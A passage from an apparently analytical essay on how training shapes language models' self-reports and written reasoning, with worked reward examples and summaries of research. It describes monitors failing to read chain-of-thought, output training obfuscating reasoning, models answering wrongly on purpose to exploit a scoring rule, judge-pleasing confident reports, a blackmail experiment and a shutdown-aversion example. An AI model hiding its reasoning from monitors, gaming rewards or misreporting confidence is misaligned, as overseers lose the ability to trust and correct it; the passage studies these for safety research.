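With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, this comes to about 0.70 for correct reasoning and −0.30 for incorrect reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common. The theorem assumes that α is larger than β, on the grounds that pretraining has already given models logical habits. If the two were equal, training would favor neither kind of reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts the reasoning short to test whether answers depend on it in this way.

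Even where reasoning matters, all correct attempts at a question get the same reward, so the gradient cannot favor the better-reasoned ones, as *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) points out. A false account of how the model got its answer gets the same average reward as a true one if both precede a right answer equally often.

### A check on the zero

A confidence statement that comes after an answer cannot change whether the answer is right, so a reward for correctness alone should not make such statements more accurate. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with the stated confidence always following the answer. With a correctness-only reward, calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 34.4 to 31.5 percentage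 points on mathematics but rose from 46.9 to 51.5 on other subjects.

Even the small improvement on mathematics probably came from better answers, since accuracy rose by about 5 points. If the model was overconfident at every level, the published figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 94 percent before training to about 96 percent after.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a correctness-only reward with several that also scored stated confidence. The correctness-only reward tended to leave models the most overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an account by Xie and colleagues in which imitation training tends to produce calibrated confidence, while reward optimization produces overconfidence. The zero gradient explains why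 a correctness reward doesn't reduce existing overconfidence, but not how it could create any. That would take some other influence, such as a judge who favors confident answers or a side effect of other weight changes.

### Three ways for a report to change the reward

- The report changes the action, and the new action earns a different reward.
- A judge, which may be a person or a program, reads the report and scores it.
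- The report takes up length, and developers penalize long outputs or cut them off.

Only the first requires the report to affect the model's behavior, and even then, an effect on behavior is not enough for the report to be rewarded. If "I am not sure" makes a model check its work but checking never changes the answer, the report affects behavior and still is not rewarded.

A length penalty pushes a model to drop self-reports. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and developers subtract 0.001 for each token. A ten-token statement of doubt then lowers the reward by 0.01, so training favors keeping it only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. A decorative report doesn't raise that chance, so it should gradually disappear. Without a length penalty or a judge, nothing in the reward removes it.

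### A report that competes with a direct route

A model can often act on an internal signal without reading what it wrote about it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model writes either "I know this" or "I should look this up", then decides whether to run a search. It gets a reward of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. With probability q it follows its report, which recommends the right decision with probability p. Otherwise it decides directly from its activations, and is right with probability d. The average reward is

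J = qp + (1 − q)d

and its derivatives are

dJ/dp = q
dJ/dq = p − d

The reward makes a self-report more accurate only in proportion to how often the model follows it. It reinforces following the report only if that is more reliable than acting without it.

Suppose p and q change at speeds equal to their derivatives and stay between 0 and 1, while d stays fixed.

| Starting values | Course of training | Result |
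|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, d = 0.9, q = 0.2 | Following the report costs reward, so q falls. The report improves only a little before q reaches 0. | p stops near 0.68 and the report is decorative. |
| p = 0.8, d = 0.55, q = 0.2 | Following the report pays, so q rises, and p rises faster as q grows. | The model always follows a report that has become fully reliable. |
| p = 0.6, d = 0.9, q = 0.5 | q falls to 0.4, but by then p has reached 0.9. Both then rise. | The model always follows a report that has become fully reliable. |
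| p = d, q = 0 | Both derivatives are zero. | Nothing moves. |

In the first case, p gets no gradient once q is zero. A fully reliable report would beat the direct route, but the model never reaches it because the report becomes more accurate only while the model uses it. The third case starts with an equally unreliable report, but the model follows it more often at first, so the report keeps improving. With these equal speeds, the dividing line is an initial q of 0.3, the gap between d and p. Real networks won't have equal speeds, so the exact line means little, but how often the model uses the report early on can still decide the result.

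The direct route may also improve with training. Since dJ/dd = 1 − q, it improves faster the more the model relies on it, which further favors whichever route the model already uses.

The same problem arises when researchers train artificial agents to communicate. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes a speaker that sends random symbols and a listener that ignores them. Neither agent gains by changing alone, because good messages are useless if the listener ignores them, and listening to random ones does not help. Eccles and colleagues explain that in some tasks slightly informative messages are not enough to start communication, because a listener with one clearly best action should still ignore messages that are almost random. To get the agents started, they added training terms that rewarded the speaker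 for sending different messages in different situations and the listener for reacting to them. Some small agents with a built-in self-monitoring module have also ended up ignoring it.

### When a judge reads the report

A judge can change a report that the model itself never uses. In the search example, suppose a judge gives a bonus of 0.1 for a confident-sounding "I know this". Let h be the share of reports that the model words to please the judge, and suppose this makes them less accurate, so that p = 0.8 − 0.5h. The average reward becomes

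J = qp + (1 − q)d + 0.1h

and its derivative with respect to h is 0.1 − 0.5q. If the model ignores its reports (q = 0), the derivative is 0.1, so h rises to 1 and p falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The reports have changed completely without affecting a single search. If the model follows its reports more than a fifth of the time, the loss of accuracy outweighs the bonus and h falls instead.

The bonus can also make a useful report useless. When d = 0.55, following the report helps at first because p is 0.8. Once h passes 0.5, p drops below 0.55, and gradient descent trains the model to ignore the report.

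Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a network called a reward model learns from human preferences to score answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses and found that reward models rated a response higher when its confidence score was higher, whether people had originally preferred or rejected it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. In the human preference data used to train such models, people disliked expressions of doubt but showed no preference for certainty.

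*One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds overconfidence and sycophancy (a preference for flattering or agreeable answers) in state-of-the-art reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty can add to the pressure against hedging, because reward models already mark down correct answers that contain hedges and the penalty removes those hedges. Its experiments did not directly test whether this increases reliance on stated confidence.

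After pressure of this kind, stated confidence may contain very little information. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models and found that for five of them, each model's confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence mainly indicated which model had answered. The finding does not show which part of training was responsible.

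A judge can also make reports more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c = p. This reward cut the calibration error on mathematics to 14.5 points. Training made the report more accurate, but the report still came after the answer and so could not influence it. Developers can reward models for confessing misbehavior in the same way.

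Even with such a reward, the model learns little about reports it rarely writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the push on each confidence value is

π_i (u_i − J)

where π_i is the probability of writing that value, u_i is its average reward and J is now the average over all values. Before training, the three models they examined gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses. Low values therefore had little chance to earn reward, even where they would have been accurate. To fix this, they first fine-tuned the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale, which reduced the error after reinforcement learning from 14.5 to 8.6 points.

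Rewarding a self-report can also worsen the behavior it describes. Tan and colleagues showed that some scoring rules reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly and reporting low confidence. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −2c², where c is the model's reported confidence. A model that tries its best and honestly reports its chance of being right scores 2c² − c on average, which is negative whenever c is between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 scores almost 0. Under this rule, a small Qwen model's accuracy on the hardest questions in a reading test was 9.6 percent, compared with 21 percent under a correctness-only reward. Halving the squared penalty removes the incentive to answer wrongly, because the honest average becomes c², which is never negative. With that change, accuracy on the same questions was 20 percent.

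This can happen even if the report has not influenced the model's answers. The reward depends on the report and the answer together, so the gradient can change either one to fit the other.

### Learning to read self-reports from human text

Pretraining has no reward for results. For a passage of human text with a self-report r followed by an action a, the loss is

−log π(r | x) − log π(a | x, r)

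where x is the text before the report. The first part only teaches the model to imitate the report. The second teaches it to use the report when predicting what the writer does next.

This second skill lowers loss on human text, because self-descriptions predict what people go on to do. Suppose writers describe checking their work 60 percent of the time after "I'm not sure" and 10 percent of the time after "I'm sure", and the two phrases are equally common. A model that ignores the phrases can at best predict checking with 35 percent probability, which gives an average loss of 0.93 bits. Using the phrases reduces this to 0.72 bits. Gradient descent will favor using them, because doing so lowers the loss by about 0.21 bits per passage.

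When the trained model itself writes "I'm not sure", the words enter its context and raise the probability of checking to 60 percent, just as they would in a human document. If we replace them with "I'm sure", the probability drops to 10 percent, so the report causes a change in the model's behavior.

When a human writer expresses doubt and then checks their work, the feeling of doubt may have caused both, so the words need not have caused the checking. The model cannot observe that feeling, so it learns to use the words as evidence of it. When the model later writes such words itself, they make it more likely to check, so a correlation that came from a common cause in the writer becomes a causal connection in the model.

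None of this requires the model to feel or register any doubt. It might write "I'm not sure" because people usually write that about questions of this kind, then check because checking usually follows. The report would be effective but not grounded. A comment on the forum post *skepticism about introspection in llms* says that learning to predict people's introspective statements trains a model in acting rather than in introspection. It allows that accurate introspection might be the easiest way to imitate a person introspecting if the model's processes were already close enough to a human's.

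A weaker resemblance between models and people may be enough to partly ground self-reports in a model's internal states. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so a model's own uncertainty can help predict where a person would express doubt. Pretraining would then connect the report to the internal state, but only as far as that state helps predict what a person would write. Where a person's description wouldn't match the model's internal state, pretraining favors the person's description. For example, it favors a description of working through arithmetic step by step even if the model can do the calculation immediately.

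### What the gradient carries through a written word

Attention can carry gradients from a later token back to an earlier report. The model reads its earlier activations when it predicts the current token, so an error in that prediction also produces a gradient for those activations. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether this makes models prepare information in advance. They trained some transformers normally and others with these backward gradients blocked, so that each position learned only from its own prediction.

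In an artificial task, the model needed to compute certain values early and use them at later positions. Normal models reached errors between 0.003 and 0.1, while models with the connections cut stayed near 1, barely better than always answering zero. In ordinary text, cutting the connections made much less difference for small models such as GPT-2. The features useful for predicting the next word were mostly useful later as well. Advance preparation became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

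Activations at the words "I am not sure" can come to hold information that the words do not express, and the model can use it at later positions. Two identical statements of doubt may therefore have different effects in different contexts.

The choice of words does not receive the same kind of gradient, because sampling picks one token from a list. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the pick as it was or switches it to another token, so differentiating the pick gives no useful gradient. The policy gradient avoids this problem by trying different tokens and comparing the rewards. In pretraining the text is fixed, so the loss never measures whether a different report would have made the following words easier to predict.

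A silent internal signal thus has an advantage over a written one, because the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each of its activations. For a written report, training has to estimate from a limited number of samples which wording leads to more reward. Eccles and colleagues note that other researchers have let gradients flow through the messages between agents, which improves performance but effectively turns several agents into one. When either signal could solve a task, we should expect the silent one to be easier to learn, unless pretraining has already taught the model to use the written one.

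Training on a fixed correct answer can also teach a model to disregard its own stated reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Some training methods would still push the model at full strength to answer "6" after that text. Their method weights the push by how probable the right answer is given the reasoning, so it has little effect here. An ordinary outcome reward has no effect until the model happens to answer "6" after writing "7", but then it also reinforces the mismatch.

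### Self-reports as by-products

Training one part of a model's output can change its self-reports because the same weights produce both. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case in small networks. Two agents played simple games in which each could send a message before acting. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action, and in one example an agent seemed to announce what it would do. But when the researchers changed the message, the other agent acted as before in 89 percent of games with two actions per player and 99.9 percent of games with eight.

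They then trained new agents, using software that replaced each message with a random one before delivery. This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which nothing later can use the report during training. For games with two actions, they measured how much a message revealed about the sender's action, where a score of zero means it revealed nothing.

| Training | Information about the sender's action |
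|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

Messages matched actions just as well when no message could have any effect, and the match nearly vanished when messages and actions no longer shared a network. The shared network had learned to sort situations by the best action in order to choose actions, and the message output used the same features. The match was therefore a by-product of those shared features. A different agent read the messages here, and the networks were tiny, but language models also compute reports and actions with shared weights.

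Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, applied the same reasoning to language models whose training penalized certain content in the final output but never scored the chain of thought. If z is the chain of thought, y the final output and P the score for the output, the score contributes two terms to the gradient:

mean[ P ∇log π(z | x) ] + mean[ P ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

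The first term strengthens any reasoning that makes a well-scored output more likely. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that already resembles a good output tends to lead to one. The second term trains the output, but the weights it changes also produce the chain of thought, so the reasoning can come to resemble the output.

Their experiments found that feedback on outputs alone can make the reasoning less informative to someone monitoring it. They reduced the problem by using separate models for reasoning and output, which removes the effect of shared weights, and by dropping the first term for the output score. Both changes lower the pressure on the reasoning, but they also hurt task performance in one of three settings.

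The two mechanisms have different implications for self-reports. A report that changes through shared weights may have no effect on what the model does. If developers train final answers to sound confident, for example, the model may also start to write "I am sure" in its reasoning, whether or not the phrase has any effect there. The first term strengthens a report only if the report raises the probability of a rewarded output, so it favors reports that influence the output. But it selects reports for their effect on the score, and a false report can have that effect as easily as a true one.

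### Comparing gradient descent with natural selection

A model learns which report to write by a process much like natural selection. Wang and colleagues' formula, π_i (u_i − J), has the same form as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the type's fitness and the average. Training cannot reinforce a report that the model never samples, however useful it would be, just as selection cannot favor a mutation that never occurs.

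Inside the network, gradient descent is more precise than natural selection. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so it cannot select for a coat's warmth separately from its heaviness unless some animals have one without the other. A gradient measures each weight's separate contribution to the loss. Gradient descent still produces by-products, because one weight can serve several functions.

Natural selection favors the loss of brain structures that do nothing, because brain tissue uses energy. A language model of a given size, however, does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the token is useful, so a self-report that doesn't affect behavior can persist indefinitely unless developers penalize length. James's argument that a useless trait would not have survived selection is therefore weaker for a language model than for an animal.

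In an online debate about trusting models' self-reports, one participant argued that learning in the brain is mostly local, with each neuron adjusting to its neighbors, so rare or minor errors may never correct patterns far from the senses. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, instead adjusts everything that contributed to an error, every time. Training should therefore shape what a model writes when asked to introspect toward a successful response more thoroughly than learning shapes human introspection. As evidence, the participant observed that people who ask models to introspect tend to find whatever they were looking for.

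Another participant argued the opposite: accurate introspection helps a model manage its own thinking, so stronger optimization might produce more of it, while the looser optimization in human learning would mostly add noise. Even a false self-description could become true if the model constantly consulted and followed it. The first participant agreed that this might sometimes happen, but replied that current transcripts looked more like attempts to appear successful, and that a false self-report can be more useful than a true one. A third objected that the argument from local learning seems to prove too much, since people need far fewer examples than language models do.

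Backpropagation alone does not settle this dispute. Gradients reach every activation that contributed to an output, but they do not pass through the sampled words of a report, so the model learns which words to produce only from differences in reward. In the search example, the same learning rule made reports fully reliable when the model followed them and the reward depended on the decision, but pleasing and mostly wrong when the model ignored them and a judge rewarded confidence. The second participant's self-fulfilling description is an example of the first case, because the model must follow the description for it to come true. The observation that people find what they look for fits the second case, though a model that imitates how people respond to leading questions would behave the same way.

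## When a model has to use what it writes about itself

A report that a model computes from its own activations contains no information that those activations lacked. Suppose the activations are S, the report is R = f(S), and the model chooses its action by some rule g(S, R). The rule h(S) = g(S, f(S)) always gives the same action without using the report. If later positions can attend to S and compute h, the report is redundant, because the model can get as much reward without it.

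A self-report can affect a model's behavior even when the model could do without it. A model that learned from human text to check its work after writing "I'm not sure" may keep doing so, even if a direct link from its confidence to checking would have worked equally well. But reward wouldn't necessarily favor the written route.

The report stops being redundant when later positions cannot compute h in the layers they have, or when they no longer have access to S. Access to S can be lost, for example, when the model has erased its context or when another agent has to act on what the model knows. In all these cases, the direct route does worse than the report.

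Random sampling creates a smaller exception. If two plans look equally good, the activations before the choice encode only that they are tied, and the sampled words "I'll start with the parser" are the first record of which plan was chosen. Later steps have to read those words to stay consistent with that choice.

### How much a model can compute before it writes

In a model with 40 layers, later positions can attend to a partial result from layer 30 only from layer 31 upward, so at most ten more layers can build on it, however many positions follow. Layer 40's output can reach lower layers only by influencing which token comes next. Once written, that token enters at layer 1, and the next pass has 40 layers to work on it. Extra positions without useful words let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of calculations that depend on each other.

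Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, between one point that people can read and the next. Adding up n numbers counts as a chain of log₂ n operations, because a network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. It excludes enormous circuits, because a giant table of every possible answer would make any computation look shallow.

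Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network in practice, so the published numbers are upper bounds. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. That is 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. The count starts again with each token the model writes, so a chain that passes through every one of 1,000 reasoning tokens could run to about 11.5 million operations.

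### What the theorems prove

Complexity theorists have worked out which problems a transformer can solve as the input grows, depending on how many intermediate tokens it may write. The table gives the results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that can count |
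| About log n | At most the problems in L, which a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, meaning a machine that reads symbols one by one and remembers one of a fixed number of states |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

These results follow from a general relation between written steps and computing time. A transformer that writes t steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and an ordinary computer can imitate that transformer in roughly t² + n² steps.

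Simulating every automaton without written steps is impossible only if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. Most theorists believe it is, but nobody has proved it. The positive results assume an idealized form of attention, in which each head averages equally over the positions it selects and no position attends to itself. They also assume a slightly generalized normalization step. The limits on what transformers can do hold with or without these changes. All the results let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text.

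*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a stricter limit for transformers with fixed precision. Without written steps, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is provably smaller than TC⁰. Circuits in AC⁰ cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and this limit does not rest on an unproved conjecture. Transformers that write T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided the size of their activations grows with the logarithm of the input length.

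A positive theorem of this kind shows that suitable weights exist. It does not show that gradient descent will find them.

### Tracking a series of swaps

Suppose five objects stand in a row. A model reads a list of swaps and has to report which object ends up first.

| Swap these places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
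| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |
| 3 and 4 | D E B A C |

A model that writes the order after each swap needs only the last line and the next swap to continue, so the work per line stays the same however many swaps there are. Each line is a small self-report, because it records how far the model's own calculation has got. If the model relies on these lines, changing the third result to B E D A C while leaving everything before it alone changes the final answer from D to A, so the lines are causally effective by the earlier test.

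With two objects and instructions to either swap them or leave them, the answer depends on whether the number of swaps is odd. AC⁰ circuits cannot solve this problem, so a fixed-precision transformer that writes no intermediate steps must fail once the list of instructions is long enough. With five objects, the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, and the argument for transformers with growing precision depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

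"Long enough" can be very long, however. A model can combine each pair of neighboring swaps into one rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, so even at three layers per round, a 40-layer model would have enough layers. The theorem rules out a fixed number of layers for lists of every length, but it does not show that current models need to write anything down for lists of ordinary length. That depends on whether they learned this shortcut in training.

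Some problems have no known shortcut of this kind. In iterated squaring, the model starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeats. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16, 25 and so on. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead when the divisor is large and its factors are secret. A thousand squarings then take a thousand rounds, far more than the number of layers in any current model. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* tested both kinds of problem and found that writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in transformers with few layers.

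When a task needs more rounds than the model can fit into one pass, a model that answers directly can only guess, and with five objects it is right about one time in five. Accurate notes then lead to more reward than inaccurate ones, provided the model reads them. But only the model itself has to be able to use the notes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but a monitor reading that reasoning still could not find what it was looking for.

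### Notes after the context is gone

A model's activations last only as long as its context. When an agent works for days, software may clear the context between sessions, or replace the transcript with a summary when it gets too long to fit. Only the notes or summary, and whatever the agent changed in the outside world, carry over to the next session.

The outside world can make some notes redundant. If an agent has written half a program, the next session can open the files and run the tests, so a note that the tests pass only saves time. But failed attempts often leave no trace in the files. Suppose a bug has five possible fixes, exactly one of which works, and the agent has tried three without success. With a note of those failures, the next session needs 1.5 further attempts on average. Without the note, it needs an average of 3 if it tries the fixes in random order. It may well do worse,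 because it has the same weights as before and is likely to favor the same three fixes. If it tries those first, it needs 4.5 on average.

A false note influences the agent's behavior just as much as a true one. If the agent wrongly records that it has already tried the fix that works, it may not try that fix in the next session. Within a single context, the model could check the claim against the transcript of its actions, but once that context is gone, it can check the claim only against the files.

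Whether training rewards good notes depends on where developers end an episode. If the episode includes the next session, that session's result counts toward the score of every earlier token, including the notes, so training makes notes that lead to better work more likely. If each session gets its own reward and the episode ends when the context does, a note's effect on the next session never enters the gradient. The notes may still affect that session, but training has not selected them for that effect.

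Evidence from deployed agents shows that memory matters over long runs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the notes a model writes. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Training changes many things at once, so better memory may not be the whole explanation. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize on how the OpenAI model handles unfamiliar game-like puzzles. The model kept a compact record of the current level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of various mechanisms, and it mapped operations to the exact controls. It scored 63 percent on the benchmark, and 99 percent with different software around it. Good play and good notes could both come from an accurate internal picture of the game. A direct test would change one recorded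 length, clear everything except the record and see whether the next move follows the false number.

### Reports from one agent to another

When several agents divide a task, none can attend to another's activations. A statement of confidence that would be redundant inside one model can then be very useful to the other agents.

Suppose two agents answer the same question and a coordinator must pass on one answer. Each agent is equally likely to be confident, in which case it is right 90 percent of the time, or unsure, in which case it is right 50 percent of the time. The two agents' states are independent. A coordinator that cannot tell the states apart passes on a right answer 70 percent of the time. If both agents report their states honestly, the coordinator can choose a confident agent whenever there is one, which is three times out of four. Accuracy rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5,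 or 80 percent.

The gain depends on what the agents are rewarded for. If they all share a reward for the coordinator's accuracy, they have an incentive to report honestly. But if each agent earns a reward whenever the coordinator picks its answer, both do best by always claiming confidence, so the reports become useless and accuracy returns to 70 percent.

Pretraining has already taught language models a shared language, so they are less likely to ignore each other's messages than the agents Eccles and colleagues trained from scratch. But a report in this setting affects the coordinator's behavior, and not necessarily the behavior of the agent that wrote it, even when both are copies of the same model.

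### Which self-reports a model needs

The same sentence can be redundant in one setting and necessary in another. The examples here are invented.

| Self-report | While the context remains | After the context is gone |
|---|---|---|
| "After 400 swaps the order is B E A D C" | Needed if the model cannot do the tracking in one pass | Needed, unless the model repeats the work |
| "I tried restarting the server and it failed" | Redundant, because the attempt is in the transcript | Needed, unless a log recorded the failure |
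| "I'll fix the parser before the display" | Needed mainly if the choice was close to random | Needed if the new session might choose differently |
| "I'm not sure about this date" | Redundant if later steps can read the internal signal | Often redundant, because the same question tends to raise the same doubt |
| "I don't want to be shut down" | Mostly redundant | Mostly redundant, because any such disposition is in the weights |

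The last row differs from the others because clearing the context doesn't remove a disposition that training put into the weights. The next session will have the same disposition in the same situation, whether or not an earlier session wrote it down. This fits the blackmail experiment, in which plans influenced the decisions more than stated motives did, but that evidence is only suggestive because one scenario can't establish a general difference between motives and plans.

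Statements of feeling mostly belong with motives, but some summarize events. "I'm getting nowhere with this approach" sounds like frustration, but it can summarize 20 failed attempts that the next session has no record of. Confidence can also fall into different categories. If a model becomes unsure of a date only after a long written comparison of sources, its doubt is an intermediate result, and a new session given only the question may not share it.

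### As models do more without writing

Newer models can solve harder problems before they write anything, so the limit set by serial depth is rising. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. Across 43 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached roughly three minutes, according to the summary on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026). This time doubles about half as fast as the equivalent for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubles every 182 days. If both trends held for two years, the time without written reasoning would grow about fourfold and the time with it about sixteenfold. The hardest tasks a model can do would then depend more on written reasoning, even though any given task would become easier to do without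 it.

A later result suggests a faster pace, at least in mathematics. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* The previous best among tested models was about six minutes. These figures cover one subject and use a different human baseline, so they cannot be added to Redwood's series. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

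Better pretraining is one cause. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover (2026) collects more evidence that lower perplexity is correlated with better reasoning without written steps in a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

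Architecture can also raise the limit directly. Ignoring constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth grows in several designs, in terms of the number of layers (L), the size of the activations (D), the number of tokens (T) and the number of hidden reasoning steps (C).

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that writes readable text | L (log T + log D) |
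| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds hidden vectors back into itself in place of words | L C (log T + log D) |
| Any model with unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) predicts that a related measure will grow slowly if developers keep enlarging standard transformers, but could increase sharply if they adopt designs that reason in hidden vectors. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before each token, for part of Astra. Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers does, so such a model may need fewer written steps, but a larger model would benefit in the same way.

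These bounds depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the intermediate drafts, and at 1.1 times if they can.

Being able to reason longer without writing does not help a model remember across sessions. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing still loses the result when software clears its context, unless it has saved the result somewhere. Developers could also remove this need for text by storing activation vectors between sessions instead. The next session could then use what the last one computed, even if neither the model nor anyone else had put it into words.

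## Whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning affect answers

In theory, an outcome reward strengthens written reasoning only where the reasoning changes the result, and a model can often reach the result without it. Several research groups have measured how much trained models' answers depend on their written reasoning. Most of that reasoning is about the problem rather than the model, but a line such as "96 − 15 = 81" also records the model's progress, as do the lines that track a series of swaps.

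### Two scores for a chain of thought

The most direct test is *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, in which a group based mainly at Stanford University scored models' reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. Their first score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the text. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record p_k, the probability of the answer it gave after the full reasoning. For reasoning of T tokens,

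CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, each treated as the chance of a yes in a yes-or-no choice. It is 0 when they are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model gives its answer with probability 0.95 after the full text. If the probability is also 0.95 when the text is cut off at any earlier token, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.2 for the first 80 percent of the text and then jumps to 0.95, each cut in that first 80 percent contributes 0.48, and CIR is about 0.38.

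CIR is an average over positions, so it also depends on when the answer stops changing. If a model needed its first sentence to find the answer and then wrote another page, its CIR would be close to 0.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can follow the written reasoning. GPT-4o mini reads the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. SR does not measure whether the reasoning influenced the model that wrote it.

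### What reinforcement learning did on 40 puzzles

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The models could follow instructions but had not yet been trained to write reasoning before an answer. The tasks were 40 kinds of automatically graded puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection. For each kind, the researchers trained on 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

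With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In the most extreme case, Llama's reasoning on futoshiki, a number puzzle, shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

The researchers then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained without reasoning were 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one score ended high, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. So on many of these puzzles the written reasoning was redundant, and training instead improved the model's ability to answer directly, as can happen in the search example.

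That example also implied that early use of a report would affect whether training kept it. The results loosely fit this. Tasks with higher CIR before training tended to have higher CIR afterwards (a correlation of 0.40), and the correlation for SR was 0.62.

On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. An outcome reward can therefore make answers depend on reasoning when reasoning can greatly improve accuracy.

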